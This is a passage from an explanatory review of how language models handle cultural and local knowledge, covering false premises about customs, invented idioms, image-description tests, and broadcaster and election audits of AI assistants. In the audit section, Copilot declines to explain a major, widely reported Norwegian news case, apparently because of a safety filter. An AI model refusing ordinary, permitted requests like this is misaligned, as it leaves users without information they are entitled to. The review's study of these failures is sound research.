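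Accuracy depended heavily on how the prompt presented the false custom. When the prompt credited the statement to a guide to local customs, no model gave the right answer more than 8% of the time. When the user stated the custom and then expressed doubt about it, the figures rose to 43%, 60% and 91%. Retrieval may therefore mislead models, because a web page that misdescribes a custom also looks like a source. Deferring to the prompt isn't always a mistake, though. A user who describes a custom may belong to the community, and the Cultural Atlas describes whole countries, where some families do the opposite of what it says is customary.

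### Invented sayings and plausible descriptions

In April 2025, people discovered that Google's AI Overviews, the automated answers above its search results, explained sayings that didn't exist. According to Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*, the feature said "You can't lick a badger twice" means that you can't trick the same person twice. The software developer Simon Willison made up "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" and received an equally confident interpretation. Android Authority noticed that the results page for the badger saying also reported no matches for the exact phrase. The explanation didn't reflect this evidence that the saying might be invented.

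These were individual trials, so they give no error rate. Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) report some rates for Persian in *FFE-HALLU*. They prepared 200 false idioms and proverbs, some by altering real ones, such as changing "The moon won't stay behind the clouds" to "The sun won't stay behind the clouds". They asked six models whether each was genuine. GPT-4.1 accepted 15% of the false ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 62% and Gemma 3 27B 83%.

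These rates are averages over two wordings of the question, one asking whether the expression was real and the other whether it was fake. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 63% of the invented expressions as real under one wording and 3.5% under the other. It must often have given the same yes-or-no answer to both questions, so its results are a poor measure of its knowledge of Persian.

Hosseini and colleagues also gave the models a meaning and asked for a real Persian idiom that expressed it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a literal phrase or a made-up idiom about 15% of the time, the lowest rate of the six, although it had accepted most of the false idioms in the other task. GPT-4.1 did so about 19% of the time and Qwen3-235B about 69%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

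The same weakness appears when models judge descriptions of pictures. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 9,990 image-based items from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Each image came with one true statement and two false but culturally plausible ones. For a picture of a khanjar, a traditional dagger, one false statement called it a ceremonial sword for dances and the other called it a hunting knife. Models judged each statement separately. The table shows how often a model that accepted the true statement also accepted at least one false one.

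| Model | English | Modern Standard Arabic | Egyptian and Levantine dialects (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 10% | 14% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 19% | 30% | 32% |
| Fanar-Oryx (Arabic-focused) | 12% | 14% | 15% |
| AIN (Arabic-focused) | 14% | 55% | 79% |

All four models accepted false statements more often in Arabic than in English, and most often in dialect. In dialect, AIN accepted 97% of the true statements but rejected only 38% of the false ones, so it accepted most statements whether or not they were true. Fanar-Oryx's low rate of accepting false statements is less impressive because it also accepted only 71% of the true statements in dialect, down from 94% in English.

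GPT-4.1 translated the statements into dialect, and awkward translations could explain part of the increase. The order of the answer and reasoning also affected the rates, but the effect varied by model. When Mousi and colleagues asked for an answer before a justification, AIN's rate in dialect fell from 79% to 43%. Asking for the reasoning first raised Fanar-Oryx's rate from 15% to 39% but lowered Gemma's from 32% to 24%.

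### Disputed meanings

Much less research measures how models handle real disputes. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes the general failure as a model settling on one meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones. Its examples include a tutoring chatbot that treated the green light in *The Great Gatsby* as having a fixed meaning, and religious chatbots that reduce a tradition of many interpretations to one.

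People also settle ambiguous questions, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models differ because they do it for huge numbers of users, users often treat the polished answer as final, and the answer has no identifiable author to challenge. They accept that a model must often choose one interpretation to be useful. Their paper is a conceptual argument with examples, so it can't show how often models choose one when they shouldn't.

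*Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (Kommers, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) measured a related tendency with the card game Dixit. A player gives a clue to a surreal picture and scores only if some but not all of the other players identify it. For one card, a human player said "Let it go", a reference to the film *Frozen*, and three of the four other players identified the card. One model's clue was "A woman in a long blue cloak", which fits only that card. Across 350 rounds, the six open models tended to be too specific and almost never referred to anything cultural. Prompting them to think about how others would interpret the clue helped only partly. This is only indirect evidence about disputed customs, because a Dixit player has to create ambiguity, while an assistant has to report ambiguity that already exists.

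### Why the problem might last

Better models may not solve all of this, because many customs have few written records. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a Persian superstition that permits sweeping by day but forbids it at night. People usually learn such rules from others' reactions instead of explicit instruction, so they have little reason to write them down. Some languages also have little text of any kind. Madhusudan and colleagues cite a finding that Assamese, Odia and Kannada have 10 to 100 times less web text than Hindi. A written account may also describe only the most common custom, so more text of the same kind wouldn't teach a model about the exceptions.

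Qualified checkers are also scarce. Bhagat and colleagues had fewer than two annotators per place, so one person's experience usually decided what counted as an error. Hosseini and colleagues limited their test to Persian because all their annotators were native Persian speakers. They found that only native speakers who knew the culture well could identify the subtler fabrications.

The lack of an automatic check may be the largest obstacle. In mathematics and programming, a proof checker or a set of tests can grade the huge numbers of attempts that reinforcement learning needs, but no program can verify what a ritual means to the people who perform it. A language model can act as judge, but Hosseini and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, even with web search, agreed with native speakers only 58% to 79% of the time when grading idioms. The models had particular trouble recognizing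 when an expression didn't exist. A model trained on such grades could learn to produce fabrications that the judge accepts.

This argument is strong for disputed meanings but weaker for the other cases. Researchers can generate false premises automatically once they have a reliable description of a custom, and a dialect survey can show what a word means in each region. For customs that vary, a survey can measure the share of people who follow each one, and a program can then score a model's estimates against those shares. In the invented town, estimates of 60%, 30% and 10% would have a total squared error of zero, while an estimate of 100% for white would have an error of 0.26 (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1²). However, somebody has to survey each community first.

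### Native data, clarifying questions and reported variation

Training on a community's own material should help where records are sparse. The study of Polish names described earlier supports this, since models with additional training on Polish text were better at recognizing how well known a name was. Specialization alone isn't enough, though, since both Arabic-focused models in the image test had serious weaknesses in dialect.

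Arif and colleagues trained models using correct customs from 67 countries, taken from the Cultural Atlas rather than directly from community members. For eight other countries, the share of answers that matched the documented custom rose by 4 to 8 percentage points. But the models became even more likely to accept a false premise, apparently because they had learned to follow whatever custom the prompt stated. Llama's share of correct answers to prompts with a false premise fell from 17% to 6%.

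Adding examples that corrected a false premise raised the three models' results on the same eight countries to between 86% and 93%, but the models then followed true statements about customs less often, by about 5 to 7 points. Arif and colleagues warn that such a model may dismiss a person who describes a real custom of their own community. In the invented town, for example, it might tell someone from the 10% who wear ordinary clothes that they are wrong about their own family.

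An assistant could also ask which region or family the user means. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognize an ambiguous question but rarely ask for clarification when they have to answer it, and that giving them retrieved documents makes them even less likely to ask. Rewarding such questions in training, as the paper recommends, could help, though the paper did not test cultural questions specifically. Asking works well for regional terms, because users usually know where they are. It works less well for the visitor in the mourning example, who may not know which custom the family follows, and it can't settle a disputed meaning.

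When a cultural matter is ambiguous or disputed, the assistant has to describe the variation, which requires knowing how large it is. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a survey of more than 25,000 people. The models estimated how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 everyday scenarios. On average, they put the differences between societies at 43% to 49% of their measured size. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33 between their estimates and the survey results. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper.

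In a smaller trial, asking in the local language removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in variation, depending on the model. But no model reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether asked in English or Arabic. Eriksson and colleagues can't say whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts failed to bring it out. They also compared whole societies, so models may do better or worse on differences within one. If the pattern is similar within societies, an assistant that tried to report the variation in the invented town would make it sound smaller than it is.

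## Studies of users and of assistants in everyday use

People who get a wrong answer from a chatbot may doubt it, check it or act on it. Blanchard, Garvey and O’Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, separate these reactions and note that earlier research often confused them. A traveler may doubt the date of a festival but still book the train, because checking takes too long.

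### How people judge assured answers

Users can't normally see the probability a model assigns to its answer, so they have to judge from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2024) compared three models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. People's confidence was generally less well calibrated, and it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

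Both gaps narrowed when the wording of the explanation depended on the model's internal confidence. In two of three experiments, there was very strong evidence that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones (a Bayes factor above 100, meaning the data were over 100 times more likely if there was a real difference than if there was none). The evidence was weaker in the third, with a factor of about 6. But the researchers got this result by selecting among explanations that participants had already judged, so it is an estimate of what an assistant that worded its answers this way would achieve. It also depends on the model having a useful internal signal, which some of the smaller models described earlier lacked.

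General warnings seem to do much less. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, in *AI talking science*, tested a disclaimer about a chatbot's uncertain training data on 508 people who read its answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen. The disclaimer made no significant difference to their trust. This doesn't rule out an effect, but the result makes sense, because a warning that applies to every answer gives readers no reason to doubt a particular one.

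*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi et al., 2025) reports that people relied on answers with phrases that express certainty, such as "I'm sure that", 65% of the time on average. Rathi and colleagues multiplied this rate by how often a model gave wrong answers with such phrases, to estimate the chance that a person would rely on a confidently worded error. For GPT-4o, the most accurate model they tested, the estimate was nearly 10% across languages, which implies that the model made such errors about 15% of the time.

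The risk could be much higher for local facts. GPT-5.5 got 43% of the MSQA questions wrong, so if people relied on its answers at the same 65% rate, they would accept a false answer to about 28% of the questions. This estimate is rough, because many of those answers were probably plain statements without a phrase like "I'm sure", and people may rely on plain statements less.

The models also express more doubt in some languages than in others. Rathi and colleagues had to leave Mandarin out of their experiments with people because the models hardly ever produced weakly confident wording in that language. People who use these models in Mandarin would therefore rarely see a hedge.

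A chatbot's tone can persuade people even when it doesn't claim to be certain. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people placed more trust in a more conversational chatbot, even when it was badly wrong. According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you, but a simple habit can help*, 477 people used a fake health assistant that gave false information, including a claim that ginger could outperform chemotherapy. The conversational version remembered details, made small talk and typed out its replies gradually, while the other gave instant, impersonal replies.

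This shows that a style developers might choose to make a product pleasant can also make its errors more believable. A friendly reply can still express a lot of doubt, so the result isn't evidence that people share reward models' preference for high confidence scores.

Liao and Sundar also gave people a button to check the claims. Having the button made almost no difference. People who used it trusted the chatbot much less afterward, but only half used it when given the choice. Lower trust was the right reaction here because the information was false. In ordinary use, many answers are correct, so checking would also have to leave people confident in those, and this experiment doesn't show whether it does.

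Better models don't automatically lead to better decisions, either. Naked Capitalism's *Half of AI Health Answers Are Wrong Even Though They Sound Convincing* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which chatbots could give the right medical answer almost 95% of the time. People who used the same chatbots got it right less than 35% of the time, no better than people who didn't use them. Gaps in the models' knowledge can't explain most of these failures. Perhaps people left out important details or didn't recognize the right suggestion. Testing a model only on complete questions would miss these problems.

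### Can a cultural outsider detect an error?

People who know a subject can still miss mistakes about it. If fans who had passed a quiz on *The Lord of the Rings* read a chatbot's answers about the book, some would probably miss errors about facts they had never learned, because people can pass a quiz without knowing every detail. Tolkien's world is a reasonable stand-in for an unfamiliar culture, since nobody can work out its names, histories and customs from general knowledge.

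A cultural outsider knows even less. Someone who has never attended a Murut funeral can't check the number of gong strikes against memory, and a wrong number sounds no stranger than the right one. The claim about ginger and chemotherapy at least conflicts with what most adults know about cancer.

Outsiders can still catch an answer that contradicts itself or the question. For example, anyone can see that "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" doesn't fit the letters PGGB. But many wrong answers on MSQA confused one custom or event with another from the same region or topic, which leaves no contradiction for outsiders to notice.

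The chatbot's answers are also harder to check. Few of the non-English questions in MSQA had direct evidence in English, so an outsider who searched in English would usually find nothing that confirmed or refuted the answer, and could easily mistake a page about a neighboring custom for confirmation.

Insiders have an advantage, but they can be wrong about customs outside their own community. One reader in the TALES study rejected a wedding ritual that Tamil Brahmins do practice. Outsiders therefore probably miss most errors about obscure local facts, but none of the experiments above compared them with insiders. A direct test could show Thai and non-Thai readers the same true and false statements about Thai mourning customs, first without a search engine and then with one.

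Trust in chatbots also seems to be high in some of the places where local errors are a particular concern. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 10% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Most of the growth came from Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. Use and trust were relatively high in Nigeria, Kenya, India and South Africa, and lower in Britain, Germany and the United States.

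In the NaijaFacts experiment, models did much worse on Nigeria than on Britain or the United States. But the experiment tested recall of statistics and the survey was about news, so the two together don't prove that Nigerians trust chatbots more than they should.

The survey also found that 4% of respondents often or always click from a chatbot to its sources, compared with 19% for search engines. The 4% is a share of all respondents, including those who don't use chatbots, so the share among chatbot users must be higher.

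### News answers in 14 languages

In those experiments on trust, researchers controlled what people saw. Auditors instead put questions to finished products, with their web search and safety filters in place. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest audits, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages, and their journalists evaluated 2,709 answers.

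The organizers based the questions on real searches and did not choose them to be difficult. Examples include "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each question included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists judged each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added opinions that readers might attribute to the broadcaster.

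They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and at least one issue of any size in 81%. In a separate toolkit, the EBU and BBC describe a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user.

The 45% could include answers that were entirely true but had no usable source or left out important context, so it is not a rate of confident falsehoods. The closest figure to that rate is the 20% of answers with a significant accuracy problem, which includes altered quotations. This figure only approximates the rate because the journalists did not count hedged mistakes separately.

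| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | about 10% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | about 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | about 10% |

The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy issues, from 18% to 22%. Gemini's poor overall result came from its sourcing. It often attributed claims to a broadcaster, with phrases such as "according to", but gave no link or linked to a different source. The EBU and BBC suggest that the request for the broadcaster's reporting may have caused this, and most users would not include such a request. Without Gemini, the overall share of answers with a significant issue would have been about 34%.

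The error rate also depends on the unit of measurement. The journalists judged whole answers, while HalluHard judged individual claims. If each answer contains ten independent claims and 2.2% of claims are seriously wrong, about 20% of answers will contain at least one serious error. Long answers can therefore fail more often than short ones even if their claims are equally reliable.

Many of the wrong answers were out of date. About a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that he was still pope. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Other errors involved local law. Perplexity told Czech Radio that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law neither bans nor explicitly allows it.

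Assistants sometimes turned missing information into a definite claim. When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's site and concluded that, according to the site, he had not. Gemini told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that no NASA astronauts had been stuck in space and suggested the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

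The assistants almost never declined to answer. Counting extra questions that some broadcasters added, they refused 17 of 3,113 (0.5%), compared with 3% in an earlier BBC audit. The EBU and BBC also cite NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found that the share of questions chatbots did not answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, as chatbots began to search the web. Search gives an assistant material for a response on nearly any topic, even if the pages it finds don't contain the answer.

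An assistant can refuse to answer for reasons other than ignorance. In one of the few refusals, Copilot declined to explain the Frosta case, in which patients in a small Norwegian town accused a doctor of abuse. The case was one of Norway's biggest news stories, and the broadcaster NRK had covered it in detail. The subject had probably triggered a safety filter.

The broadcasters want AI companies to credit their reporting and want regulators to act, which could have made their journalists strict, particularly about sourcing. But the report prints many of the answers with the journalists' objections, so readers can confirm that errors such as naming the wrong pope are real.

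### Differences between countries and over time

Yle evaluated answers in both Finnish and Swedish, so the 22 broadcasters produced 23 sets of results, each with about 118 answers. The table shows how widely the results varied. The last column shows the calculated range expected if every set had the same underlying rate and differed only by chance.

| Significant issue | Overall | Lowest set | Highest set | Range expected by chance |
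|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 45% | 26% | 67% | 36–54% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 8% | 40% | 13–27% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% | 51% | 22–40% |
| Context | 14% | 4% | 24% | 8–20% |

The differences are too large to be mainly due to chance, but they can't be attributed to language. Journalists in one newsroom may have been stricter than those in another, although the organizers tried to align their standards. Broadcasters also differ in how much they publish online and how easily a search system can read their sites. The EBU and BBC say they did not design the study to compare countries or languages.

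A program can check whether an answer links to any source, which makes this comparison less subjective. Answers in English were significantly more likely to include a link than answers overall. GPB also observed that the assistants tended to fall back on English summaries even when it asked for Georgian sources. Both findings suggest that answers in other languages are harder for users to check, even if they are no less accurate.

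The main results also reveal little about local knowledge. The organizers chose questions of global relevance and favored those that the most broadcasters had covered. Some broadcasters added questions about national or local issues, but the main percentages exclude them. The main results therefore show how assistants answer questions about world news in Lithuanian or Ukrainian, not how they answer questions about Lithuanian or Ukrainian customs.

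The BBC's earlier audit covered answers from December 2024. Six months later, the share of answers in the BBC's sample with a significant issue had fallen from 51% to 37%. Chance is unlikely to explain this drop, given 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. Accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which is within the margin of error of about 7 points. Gemini improved from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. The BBC had switched from paid to free versions of some assistants, which could have hidden some progress.

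The organizers don't seem to have repeated the full study by mid-2026. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), the EBU was still citing the 45% figure, by then a year out of date, at a United Nations event in July 2026. In the study, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the result can't show how often current assistants make such errors.

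### Voting rules before the 2026 midterms

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on a more recent audit, conducted before the US midterm elections of November 2026 for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy. The researchers put voters' questions to Claude, Copilot, ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, and two features of Google's search engine, AI Overviews and AI Mode.

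In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have led somebody to miss a deadline, try to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. For example, when asked about voting in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave online and mail registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

The overall rate of 14% matches few users' experience, because the chatbots differed greatly. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about voting in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of voting questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%.

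Anthropic replied that the researchers had used its programming interface for part of the work, so some of Claude's main safeguards may have been inactive. This concern is reasonable because the web version can include instructions or links that the programming interface lacks. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers through both and found similar results. In its statement to NPR, Microsoft did not dispute the figures. It said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections and was still testing them.

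AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) describes an earlier test, a workshop early that year where election officials and AI researchers rated more than half of five models' answers as inaccurate. One question was where to vote in a Philadelphia ZIP code, and Gemini's answer was that no voting precinct with that code existed. The later figure is much lower, and chatbots have probably improved, but the two projects used different questions, models and raters, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

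Voting deadlines are a useful comparison for cultural questions because they are local facts that vary from state to state, but each has a definite answer that officials publish in English and keep up to date. A chatbot that can search the web should do better on them than on a village procession that only one local newspaper describes. An error rate of one in three suggests that a good source on the web is not enough to prevent errors, although the much lower rates for other chatbots show that developers can largely avoid them.

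### Invented citations in court

*New sources of inaccuracy* mentions court filings in which lawyers cited cases that a chatbot made up, and a 2024 legal case over an Air Canada chatbot that misled a customer about bereavement fares. The filings show that even trained professionals with a duty to check their sources can miss confident falsehoods.

Reported court cases can't show how often lawyers file invented citations, because nobody knows how many filings are prepared with chatbots or how many invented citations escape notice. An increase in reported cases could come from more errors, more lawyers using chatbots, or closer checking by judges and opponents. HalluHard does measure failures against a known total, but its failure rate on legal claims also includes real sources that didn't fully support a claim.

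### Comparing audits with benchmarks

Audits can reveal faults in the product rather than the underlying model. Asking a model questions without search would not reveal that Gemini credited broadcasters without linking to them, or that a filter blocked a major Norwegian news story. Auditors can also use questions that people actually ask, whereas tests such as AA-Omniscience and MSQA use deliberately hard questions, so their error rates are higher than most users would see.

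Benchmarks are better than audits for finding the causes of errors. Researchers can keep the question the same while changing the language, the instructions or access to search, as they did in NaijaFacts and HalluHard. When an assistant names a dead pope as the current one, an auditor often can't tell whether it failed to search, found an old page or ignored a new one. Researchers can also use benchmarks to measure what a model knows separately from its willingness to abstain. They could learn almost nothing about abstention from the news audit because the assistants refused so few questions.

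Artificial Analysis can also test a new model soon after its release, while the broadcasters' journalists said that checking a single answer could take several hours. The EBU and BBC acknowledge that they would need a less labor-intensive method to repeat their evaluation regularly. A language model would judge the answers faster, but its judgments would be least reliable on local matters, as the Persian idiom test showed.

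Neither audit measured how often finished assistants invent details about customs, rituals or local history. MSQA is closer in subject, but its main results are from models answering without search. Local journalists could build on the broadcasters' extra local questions by writing their own about customs in their region, putting them to current assistants with search turned on, and counting hedged answers and refusals separately from plain false statements.
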